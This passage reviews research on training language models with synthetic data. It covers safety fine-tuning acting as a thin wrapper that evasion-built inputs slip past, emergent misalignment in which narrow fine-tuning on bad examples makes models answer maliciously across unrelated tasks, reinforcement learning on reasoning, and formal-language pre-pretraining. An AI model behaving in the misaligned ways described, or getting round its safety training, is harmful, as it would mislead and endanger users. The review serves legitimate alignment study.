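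In the trained networks, the outputs of $\Delta W$ likewise lay mostly in directions that $W$ did not use, and $\Delta W$ had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Even a random direction would have about 87% of its length outside the directions $W$ can use, because $W$ turns 192 numbers into 768 and its outputs can fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions. The evidence therefore comes from comparing these networks with one that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, whose changes stayed closer to the directions already in use.

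These changes separated the two kinds of input. For an activation $a$, the researchers computed

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S \rVert,$$

where $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the average activations for unsafe and safe inputs. A positive $\tau$ means that the activation lies closer to the safe average. After safety training, the two groups formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers, and DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised training did. After DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. Some compression of this kind is to be expected, because every unsafe input now requires the same output.

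The causal evidence comes from replacing $W$ with $W + \alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moved the clusters apart. Raising it above 1 strengthened refusals in the network with supervised training and preserved its performance on safe inputs. $\Delta W$ is therefore close to a wrapper, and it shares a wrapper's weakness. Inputs built to evade the training produced activations much like those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ barely affected them.

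The comparison treats safe and unsafe inputs as two groups, so it doesn't show whether the network recognises the third-level symbol itself or only some token sequences typical of it. The prediction that safety training reuses the hidden symbols is plausible here but unconfirmed.

### From the grammar to Llama

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using simple verb-object instructions. In the chat versions of both models, safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters. In Llama-2, fine-tuning had also moved the activations for unsafe instructions further from their original directions than those for safe ones, and the weight changes lay largely outside the directions that the original matrices used. But Meta has not released a Llama-2 with instruction training and no safety training, so the differences combine the effects of both stages.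 The result about weights also lacks the baseline that made it informative in the small network.

Later work on larger models has made a separate safety mechanism look less likely. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which safety or alignment training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This part improved mathematics more than an equally large random part of the update did, but it also increased harmfulness more. When they fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the part along the same directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

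Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions. This is compatible with the clusters in Llama, because two groups of points can lie apart within the same subspace. The results on weights are harder to reconcile with a transformation that serves only refusal. One likely reason for the difference is that refusal is unusually easy to isolate in the artificial language, which has one refusal token and a fixed list of unsafe combinations. Alignment training for a chatbot also changes tone, helpfulness and much else.

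The grammar preserves the order of the training stages and the dependence of safety on context, but not what makes a request unsafe. The researchers attached the label "unsafe" to certain symbols, and swapping the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would give an equally valid experiment. In ordinary text, poisoning and bombing have something in common that a model can learn before any safety training, so refusals may extend to harmful requests absent from the safety data. The unsafe symbols in the PCFG share no such property, so the experiment can't show whether safety training would reuse one.

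### Emergent misalignment in synthetic worlds

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks too. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated prompts. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning, and traced it to internal features associated with a misaligned persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and argues that researchers should study the effect as generalisation from data.

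An artificial language without any characters in it is a good place to try the second approach. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built two synthetic worlds for *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (first released in May 2026). The basic unit of these worlds is a hidden "step", which has its own small grammar and appears in the text as two to five tokens, with different wording each time. A domain is a set of 16 steps with probabilities for moving from one to another. Each input consists of a task label and a walk of three to six steps through a domain, and the network has to answer with certain steps from the walk.

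Every task has an intended and an unwanted variant. In the first-or-last task, the intended answer to the walk K, M, R, P is its last step, P, and the unwanted answer is its first, K. In the collecting task, the researchers divide all steps into two fixed sets. If K and R belong to the first set and M and P to the second, the intended answer is K and R and the unwanted answer is M and P. Both variants produce coherent answers, so the researchers can tell a network that has switched variants from one that can no longer perform either.

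Training imitated the history of a chatbot in three stages:

1. A network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 trained for 15,000 steps on both variants of every task.
2. Alignment training followed, with 3,000 steps on the intended variant in all domains and tasks.
3. Narrow fine-tuning used the unwanted variant of one task in one domain, for only eight or ten steps of 16 examples each.

Fine-tuning on at most 160 examples was enough to make unwanted answers spread widely. In the first world, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a network to pick a repeated step instead of a unique one. Unwanted answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one with almost no connection to the training domain. They also rose by 59 to 78 points on a task about the most and least frequent steps and by 28 to 39 points on the first-or-last task, but hardly at all on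 a task about majorities. Incoherent answers remained rare. The spread depended much more on the task than on the domain. Askin and colleagues found the same tendency in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

So few steps could hardly have built the ability to give unwanted answers across five domains. The network must have reused an ability that it learned in pretraining and that alignment training had suppressed. An intervention supports this. The researchers calculated the main direction in which narrow fine-tuning had shifted the sixth layer's activations, then added a multiple of it to the aligned network. The share of intended answers across all tasks and domains fell from 96% to 23%. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned network raised the share only from 55% to 64%, so this one direction was enough to cause most of the switch but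 not to reverse it.

### The share of unwanted answers in pretraining

The second world has 64 steps, eight training domains and 12 tasks. Askin and colleagues trained four networks in it, with the unwanted variant in 32.5, 55, 77.5 and 100% of pretraining examples, and kept the later stages the same. They ran two separate narrow fine-tunings from each aligned network, one on the easiest task (first-or-last) and one on the hardest (collecting). They measured the spread as the average rate of unwanted answers over the other 95 combinations of domain and task.

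After fine-tuning on the easy task, the spread was between 15 and 18% at every pretraining share. After fine-tuning on the hard task, it rose from about 7% at the lowest share to about 15% at the highest. The network could have just learned the unwanted behaviour better on the fine-tuned combination itself, so the researchers divided the spread by the rate of the behaviour on that combination. This ratio still rose from 0.20 to 0.37 for the hard task, and stayed between 0.27 and 0.31 for the easy task. Working back from the hard-task ratios, the rate on the fine-tuned combination rose only from about 35% to about 41%, so most of the increase was in how far the behaviour spread.

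Unwanted answers left over from pretraining probably do not explain the difference, even though the measure does not subtract them. Both fine-tunings started from the same aligned networks and were tested on nearly the same combinations, so these answers should have raised the results for the easy task too.

Askin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how hard the output function is to learn. A network can pick the first step of a walk without identifying any step, and it learns to do so in every domain whatever the mixture. The collecting task requires it to infer from token patterns which set each of the 64 steps belongs to, because the sets themselves are not shown. For such a task, they argue, the network needs enough examples of the unwanted variant in pretraining to form representations that work across domains, which then allow narrow fine-tuning in one domain to affect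 the others. With too few examples, what the network learns stays tied to particular domains.

This fits the results, but the measurements cover only outputs, not the representations in question. The two sets are also complementary, so a network that has perfectly learned the intended variant already has all the information it needs to determine membership in the unwanted one. More exposure may therefore have improved how the network selects and outputs the second set, rather than its knowledge of the sets.

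The wider spread could just as well come from a weakly learned intended variant as from a well-learned unwanted one, because each additional unwanted example replaced an intended one. At 100% unwanted examples, the network wasn't trained on the intended variant until alignment training. The lowest share was 32.5%, so the experiment can't show what happens when pretraining contains no unwanted answers. The trend is also based on only four networks, one for each share.

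The study's first version, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, listed the influence of pretraining composition among its main results, but the abstract of the November 2026 revision no longer mentions it. Askin and colleagues state that they have shown this influence only in the synthetic setting and that whether it holds for natural language is an open question.

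They also point out that neither variant is inherently better, and the "aligned" variant is whichever one the alignment stage teaches. Like the safety grammar, this design preserves the sequence of training stages and the overlap between tasks but removes any connection through meaning. Reckless medical advice and reckless financial advice resemble each other, and a model may have learned from ordinary text that the same kind of person gives both. In the synthetic worlds, pretraining chose the variant at random for each example, so only similar output functions linked the unwanted variants of different tasks. The experiment shows that misbehaviour can spread without a persona, but it doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' evidence that personas contribute in large models.

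### Unwanted text in natural-language pretraining

A larger share of unwanted text in pretraining can also make a model easier to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the corpus. With 10% 4chan posts, the model's toxicity score on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But after DPO, this model scored 27.5, while the model pretrained on clean text scored 38.9. The advantage was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning. With 20% 4chan posts, the score after DPO rose again slightly.

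Their explanation comes from a tiny transformer that had to represent more features than it had dimensions. When one feature was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped strongly with another feature's. The overlap shrank as the rare feature became more common, and a more distinct direction is easier to change without side effects. This is compatible with the results from the synthetic worlds, because a clearer representation of unwanted behaviour could help later training either suppress the behaviour or spread it.

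The closest natural-language test of the spread itself showed no clear effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They added synthetic documents about AI systems to the data of two models, at about 1% of the total, describing bad behaviour for one model and good behaviour for the other. Before any further training, on questions related to the documents, those about bad behaviour raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51%, and those about good behaviour lowered it to 9%. After identical chat training, the model given documents about bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the model without them, which Tice and colleagues tentatively explain in the same way as the 4chan result.

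They then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently reduced the effect. This doesn't refute the synthetic result, because the added documents made up 1% of the corpus instead of a third or more, and described the decisions of AI systems without including examples of the bad advice itself.

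If a model's pretraining mixture is unknown, its activations may help predict the effects of fine-tuning instead. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the evaluation prompts before narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these activations how well aligned the answers to individual prompts would be after fine-tuning.

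## Reinforcement learning after synthetic pretraining

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a network on its own attempts at a problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers supplied in the data. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use RL late in training, especially for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

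Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the network samples $G$ attempts, and each earns a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If $n$ attempts succeed, successes and failures get the weights

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-n}{n}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{n}{G-n}}.$$

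With one success in four attempts, the success gets a score of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four fail, they get the same score, and the network learns nothing from that problem. RL can therefore reinforce a solution only after the network has produced it by chance. But each round of training changes the network, which may then produce solutions that the original network almost never would.

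Researchers disagree about how often RL adds new solutions rather than making existing ones more reliable. They usually measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A network that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@128 of 72%. If RL raises pass@1 to 90%, it has made an existing solution reliable without adding a new one. Yue and colleagues gave the first large-scale evidence of this effect in 2025. According to *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), their RL-trained models beat the base models at small $k$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens to hundreds. By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics.

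This is hard to settle with web-trained models. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts may have been trained on a nearly identical problem, and one that fails all 500 might still have solved it in the next 5,000. A synthetic corpus removes the uncertainty about what the model was trained on, but not about whether more attempts would have produced a solution.

### Word problems built from graphs

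In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue of Carnegie Mellon University controlled the data for every training stage. Their program generates a graph of quantities, each computed from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of these atomic operations measures a problem's difficulty. The program then turns the graph into a word problem about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or films at a festival.

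One of the problems is to find how many high schools the invented city of Evervale has. Each row of the table is a node in the problem's graph, and the second column lists the nodes that point to that node.

| Quantity | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Westhaven high schools | given | 3 |
| Westhaven elementary schools | Westhaven high schools | 3 |
| Westhaven medical schools | given | 2 |
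| Westhaven total | the three rows above | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
| Brightford medical schools | Westhaven total | 8 |
| Evervale medical schools | Brightford medical schools | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Evervale high schools | unknown | x |
| Evervale elementary schools | Evervale high schools, Westhaven medical schools | x + 2 |
| Evervale total | the three rows above | 2x + 18 |

The text gives the Evervale total as 22, so x is 2. It never states that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school, so the network has to supply that fact itself. It also mentions Brightford's elementary and high schools, which the solution doesn't need.

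The network writes out its solution, and a parser turns the text back into a graph. A solution counts as correct only if the final answer is right and every required quantity has the right value and dependencies. This keeps lucky guesses from counting, which makes pass@128 much more meaningful.

### When RL reaches deeper problems

Zhang and colleagues pretrained networks with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. In the main experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained network solved nearly all of these within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then trained the network with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

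On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, the result depended on which problems were used for RL. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, and the gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither training stage had included. When the RL problems stayed within the pretraining range or had 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising. This may be because GRPO weights each attempt by comparing its reward with the rest of its group, so a group provides no signal when all its attempts succeed or all fail.

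Given these results, both sides of the dispute are right, but about different problems. The pretraining mixture also affects how much RL can add. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the hardest problems in the pretraining data and kept the RL data at 11 to 14 operations. A larger share always improved the final network, but RL contributed most when the share was about 20%. At that share, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points.

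RL on hard problems alone works less well than RL on a mixture of difficulties, though. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up, with a network pretrained on easier problems than those in the test. After RL on problems of difficulty 20 alone, the network solved 43.15% of new problems at that level. After RL on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 20, it solved 84.77%, and with a mixture that stopped at 17 it still solved 78.68%. Training only on very easy problems also failed. Presumably, a mixture works better because the network can solve the easy problems early on and still has something to learn from the harder ones.

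### How much exposure a context needs

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between contexts by pretraining networks on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems, which had only two operations, made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10% of the corpus. The researchers then ran RL on both contexts equally, at all difficulties.

When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to transfer the network's ability to the school context. With 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. So a network can learn long calculations in one context and apply them in another where it has seen only the simplest ones.

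The 1% figure is not a general threshold. It lies somewhere between two widely spaced settings, and 1% of this corpus is already about 100 million tokens. It also depends on the content of the pretraining examples and on the RL data. When the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even if RL used only zoo problems. When pretraining included 1% two-operation school problems, RL brought little transfer if at most 1% of its own problems were about schools, but raised pass@128 in the school context by more than 76 points if 10% were.

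Zhang and colleagues also compared the graphs of correct solutions to school problems with the graphs of zoo problems. The graphs were less alike for harder problems, which they interpret as a sign of new reasoning structures. But a solution counts as correct only if it reproduces the graph of its own problem, so much of the novelty must come from the test problems. The network's success on problems deeper than any in its training is better evidence of new compositions.

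### A middle stage at equal compute

Many developers add a stage between pretraining and RL, called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of data. Zhang and colleagues asked whether this stage is worth the computation it takes from RL. Training on a token costs about $6P$ arithmetic operations for a network with $P$ parameters. In RL, generating a token costs $2P$, comparing the network with a frozen copy costs another $2P$, and the update costs $6P$, for a total of $10P$. If RL uses $N$ problems with $r$ attempts of $L$ tokens each, its cost in ordinary training tokens is therefore

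$$T_{\mathrm{RL}} \approx \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L.$$

In one experiment, RL received 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of a fixed budget and mid-training received the rest. Both stages concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems in that range, 20% RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, 80% RL was best, and combining the stages beat RL alone by 10.8%.

The advantage over RL alone does not hold for pass@128 on the hardest problems, where RL alone scored highest at budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more. The compute accounting for the main comparison is unclear. The run without RL is described as using 1 billion tokens, but by the formula the 100 steps of the pure RL run are equivalent to 2.1 billion, and the appendix lists 2.1 billion for both. Even with equal compute, the runs would differ in the information they provide, because the mid-training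 data include complete worked solutions that the network would otherwise have to find on its own.

### Rewriting words one rule at a time

The arithmetic networks solved longer problems with the same kinds of step. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, University College London, July 2026) describes a case in which the steps themselves changed. It uses a grammar with 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three fixed strings. No two rules share a string, so each string can be contracted back into only one letter.

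Pretraining used chains of random expansions and contractions, such as bqt, feqt, fendt, fendka, bndka. The first three steps expand b into fe, q into nd and t into ka, and the fourth contracts fe back into b. The RL task was to contract a long word to the single letter from which it came. From the word jaocniqgda, the solution takes five steps:

1. jaocniqgda becomes ciqgda (jaocn contracts to c).
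2. ciqgda becomes csgda (iq contracts to s).
3. csgda becomes csja (gd contracts to j).
4. csja becomes ka (csj contracts to k).
5. ka becomes t.

The network had only 256 tokens for its solution, too few to apply one rule at a time on the harder problems. It could save space by going straight from csja to t, which merges steps 4 and 5. The researchers call this a macro contraction. It could also contract iq and gd at the same time, going from ciqgda to csja, which is called a parallel contraction. Together, the two shortcuts reduce the five steps to three.

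The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an invalid rewrite could earn it. The researchers therefore checked every rewrite against the grammar and classified it as a single rule, a macro, a parallel contraction or a spurious step.

Early in RL, successful solutions used mostly single rules. Macros became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook single rules by about 12,500, while parallel contractions appeared later. By the end, most macros in the network's solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

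### Whether the shortcuts were new

The program that wrote the pretraining data applied exactly one rule per step, so no pretraining step was a macro or parallel contraction. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the pretrained network 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems. It solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups, while the RL-trained network solved problems in these groups within 16 attempts. Complete solutions to the hardest problems were therefore at best extremely rare before RL, but individual shortcuts may have been less rare. Pretraining chains could contain csja, ka and t on successive lines, and a network that sometimes skips a line will produce a macro by accident. Since GRPO can reward only what the network samples, RL probably started from accidental shortcuts like this.

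A comparison with rejection fine-tuning shows what RL did with them. This method also samples attempts but discards the failures and trains the network to imitate the successes. It improved faster than RL at first, then levelled off, and it produced far more spurious rewrites. The difference follows from GRPO's weights. Suppose a certain rewrite appears in $k^+$ of the $n$ successful attempts and $k^-$ of the $G-n$ failed ones. Adding up the weights of all the attempts that contain it gives

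$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

If a spurious rewrite appears in one of two successes and in both failures, the bracket is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it reinforces the rewrite along with everything else in them. The calculation ignores parts of the full GRPO update, but it explains how RL could favour valid shortcuts without any reward for validity.

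### What pretraining has to provide

The shortcuts emerged only after some kinds of pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied a number $\rho$ that multiplies the weight of contractions when the program chooses the next step. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the probability of a contraction is 1/4 at $\rho = 1$ and 4/7 at $\rho = 4$. Higher values also make several contractions in a row more likely. After pretraining with low $\rho$, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. After pretraining with higher $\rho$, it produced more of them and did so sooner.

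The researchers tested whether the number of contractions or their arrangement mattered by training a network on a corpus with about as many contractions as at $\rho = 2$ but fewer in a row. It behaved much like the network with $\rho = 1$, so frequent practice at single contractions was not enough. Practice at sequences may help because it gives RL something to compress, as the researchers argue, or because the network starts out better at the task and earns more early rewards.

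This seems consistent with the school problems, even though RL needed only isolated two-operation examples there, because those networks had already practised long calculations in the zoo context. In both studies, pretraining had taught the network to carry out operations in sequence before RL extended or compressed the sequences.

Qu (2026) tested the same condition in *Primitives and Paths*, using three small web-trained models. Fine-tuning taught them two operations on strings of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. RL did not improve two of the models, but the third reached a pass@1 of 48%. Its logs showed that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL. For one of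 the other two, 100 worked examples of combinations raised pass@1 to 6.4%, and RL then raised it to 45.2%.

Testing operations separately can also underestimate what a model can do. Some of Qu's models learned the second operation only from worked examples that combined operations. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and RL improved these models.

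In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the separate skills. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B on synthetic biographies, then used RL to teach it to answer questions that combine a memorised fact with one in the prompt. RL generalised well only if the model had first learned both to recall facts and to read them from the prompt. The two results are compatible, because this model answered 24 to 35% of the combined questions correctly before RL, so RL had plenty of correct answers to reward.

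### Composition on the page and in the network

Both main studies support the view that RL composes old operations in new ways. The arithmetic networks used familiar operations in longer solutions, and each valid shortcut in the rewrite grammar is equivalent to several familiar contractions. But this evidence comes from the networks' outputs. Neither study probed, ablated or patched the networks to see whether they reuse pretrained mechanisms.

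Reuse is the more likely explanation for the arithmetic problems. The network writes out every step, and a step in a long solution looks much like one in a short solution. The learning rate in RL was also 200 times lower than the peak rate in pretraining, and low rates tended to preserve old mechanisms in Jain and colleagues' counting experiments.

The shortcuts are harder to interpret. A network that goes from csja to t might contract csj to k in its early layers and ka to t in later ones, using both pretrained mechanisms without writing down the middle step. Or it might have memorised that csja becomes t, as if RL had added a rule to the grammar. Both produce the same output, but if the network uses the pretrained mechanisms, a probe should find k in the middle layers, and ablating whatever contracts csj to k should also disable the shortcut.

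Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar experiment can't rule out memorisation, so they ran a second experiment. They taught the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, with meaningless tokens as gate names, and then applied GRPO with a tight limit on length. The model learned to simplify "X xor (Y xor Y)" to X in one step and did so correctly in all 20 test circuits where this applied, each with different variables. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in seven of nine cases, although neither training stage had required this shortcut. It never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X in 11 opportunities. So the model had learned more than fixed strings, but its shortcuts extended only to closely related cases. Qwen3-4B had also been trained on ordinary text, which surely included logic, so unlike in the grammar experiment, the shortcuts may not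 have been new to the model.

Most evidence about how RL changes a model's internals comes from web-trained models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked features in the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO on mathematics. The largest changes were in late layers and concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. When answers had to be in the required format, adding these features to the original model's activations raised its accuracy from 5% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored, so short RL had mainly taught the model to present answers it could already find. Longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat. The model needed certain features for arithmetic, but adding those to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain.

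*Many Biases, One Circuit* cites a study that found activations became stronger and less concentrated in particular connections after training with GRPO and a similar RL method. Such measurements show where a network changed, but not whether a new composition reuses old operations. Cheng and colleagues also leave to later work the question of how RL recruits the attention heads behind their model's two skills.

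A proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues comes closest to a full account of the mechanism, for a transformer with one layer of simplified attention. The network receives the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, along with a starting point, and must name the end of that point's chain. It may write intermediate points, but only the final answer earns a reward. The proof assumes that pretraining has made the network slightly more likely to follow links forwards than backwards. If enough training problems start near the end of a chain, RL strengthens this tendency until the network follows the chain link by link, and it can then solve longer problems too. If every problem starts far from the end, the network almost always jumps between chains along the way, so its final answer is nearly random and the reward carries almost no information about any single step. Learning time then grows exponentially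 with the length of the chain. The proof shows that RL in this small network builds on a tendency from pretraining, but it assumes that tendency instead of deriving it from a corpus.

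## Formal languages as a first stage before natural language

The rewriting networks were pretrained on the same kind of strings that they later had to contract. Other researchers train a network first on strings of brackets or grids of coloured cells, a stage they call pre-pretraining, and then on ordinary text. The text has a different vocabulary and usually makes up well over 90% of the training. This is a hard test of reuse, because the text contains no examples from the first stage and there is enough of it to overwrite almost anything the network learned there.

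Between 2020 and 2023, researchers pretrained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on data other than natural language, then tested or fine-tuned them on natural language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used music and artificial grammars in 2020. In 2022, Ri and Tsuruoka used artificial languages, and Wu, Li and Liang even used a task that only required copying the input. In 2023, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky compared languages of different complexity and found that context-sensitive ones, which allow dependencies to cross, transferred best to natural language.

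Recent work claims that a formal first stage makes language training more efficient, that a mechanism from the first stage persists and is useful afterwards, and that this mechanism handles grammar. Each claim needs separate evidence. Training could become more efficient just because the first stage leaves the weights at a better scale, even if no mechanism persists. A mechanism that does persist might do something other than handle grammar, such as find a word that appeared earlier in the text.

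### Interleaved brackets

In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and the pairs nest, as in "( [ { } ] )". The language k-Shuffle Dyck interleaves k such sequences, one for each bracket type, so pairs of different types can cross, as the square and curly pairs do in "( [ { ] ) }". Some dependencies between words cross in a similar way in Swiss German.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) looked for the formal languages that best prepare a transformer for English. One is a shuffled bracket language, in which brackets of different types don't have to nest. The generator opens a new bracket with probability 1/2 and otherwise closes one of the open types, chosen at random. After "( [ {", each of the three closing brackets therefore has probability 1/6. If the brackets had to nest, only "}" could close, with probability 1/2. To predict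 the shuffled language as well as possible, a network only has to track which types have had more opening than closing brackets so far.

They expected k-Shuffle Dyck to work well because it has dependencies like those of natural language and because transformers should be able to learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. Theoretical work suggests that transformers can do this for tasks that reduce to counting. k-Shuffle Dyck is one of these tasks, but matching several types of nested bracket takes more than counting.

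The main experiments trained networks with 160 million parameters for a first stage of 500 to 4,000 steps, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. K-Shuffle Dyck lowered the final loss most and needed only 500 steps. Nested brackets came second and worked best at about 1,000 steps. Longer first stages were harmful. Repeated strings, such as "123123", didn't help however long the first stage was, and random strings were worse than no first stage. Hu and colleagues also generated imitations of k-Shuffle Dyck that matched its frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but didn't follow the matching rule. All did worse than the real language, so its simple statistics can't account for the whole effect.

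A network with a billion parameters, trained first on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on web text, needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss as an identical network trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text alone, or 33% fewer.

### Procedural data and cellular automata

Formal languages are one kind of procedural data, which is data generated by a short explicit algorithm. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, also used tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or merging two lists. Training on a small amount of this data first reduced how much text or code a model needed. After 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached its usual loss on web text with 55% of the text, and its usual loss on program code with 67% of the code. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 66% of the text and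 75% of the code after 82 million procedural tokens.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (March 2026), Lee, Han and colleagues took their data from a generalisation of Conway's Game of Life. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the same rule and the states of its neighbours. Their grid is 12 by 12, each cell has ten possible states, and the rule is a small neural network with random weights. They turned each block of four cells into a token and joined successive grids into a sequence. To remove the most repetitive sequences, they kept only those that a standard compression program could not shrink to half their size.

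Every sequence has a new rule, which the transformer has to work out from the first few grids and apply to the next. After 164 million tokens of these sequences, a model with 1.6 billion parameters reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 13.82 on web text, compared with 14.66 without a first stage and 14.36 after a first stage on brackets. For a model with three billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, the first stage lowered perplexity by about 6%, and the model reached the baseline's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast.

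### Whether training becomes cheaper

These savings already count the tokens of the first stage, so extra training doesn't explain them. But they depend on the baseline. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, October 2026) gave every run the same compute, used between 0 and 10% of it for a first stage, and tuned the settings separately for each method. They tried k-Shuffle Dyck, cellular automata, program code and a new corpus in which the model has to look up names declared earlier. None gave a lower loss on natural text than training on language alone. In their largest comparison, which trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, neither k-Shuffle Dyck nor cellular automata improved the loss or the average score on 22 benchmarks.

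The same result held when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them, where one might expect synthetic data to help most. But the shortage was fairly mild. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the compute budget allowed about three passes through the text, and earlier work that Stern and colleagues cite found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text. The experiment doesn't show what happens once repetition stops helping.

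The first stage did help at small scales when it was added to the language training instead of replacing part of it. A 336-million-parameter model trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text reached a lower loss when it started with brackets or automata than the best model without that stage. With a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared under the initialization that worked best at that size but remained under two others.

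Initialization also explains part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues. They drew the initial values of the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a transformer's input, from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while most other weights had a standard deviation of 0.02. Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, with 400 million parameters and about nine billion tokens of web text, and found that the automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with the 8.6% originally reported. When the embeddings also started at 0.02, perplexity without any first stage fell by 9.0%, and adding the first stage no longer made a visible difference. Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best number of automaton tokens under the new setting, so the first stage might still help slightly if that number were retuned.

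Lee and colleagues had run their own initialization control on a model of the same size. Its perplexity was 17.83 with ordinary random weights and 16.32 after training on the automata. Random weights that copied simple statistics of the automaton-trained network gave 17.77, and a hand-designed initialization that imitates the attention of trained transformers gave 17.81. The benefit therefore required the learned weights themselves. But these controls concern the transformer's layers, while the later experiment closed the gap by changing the scale of the embeddings. Both results can be correct, because the first stage may build structure that random weights lack but that helps little once the embeddings start at a sensible scale.

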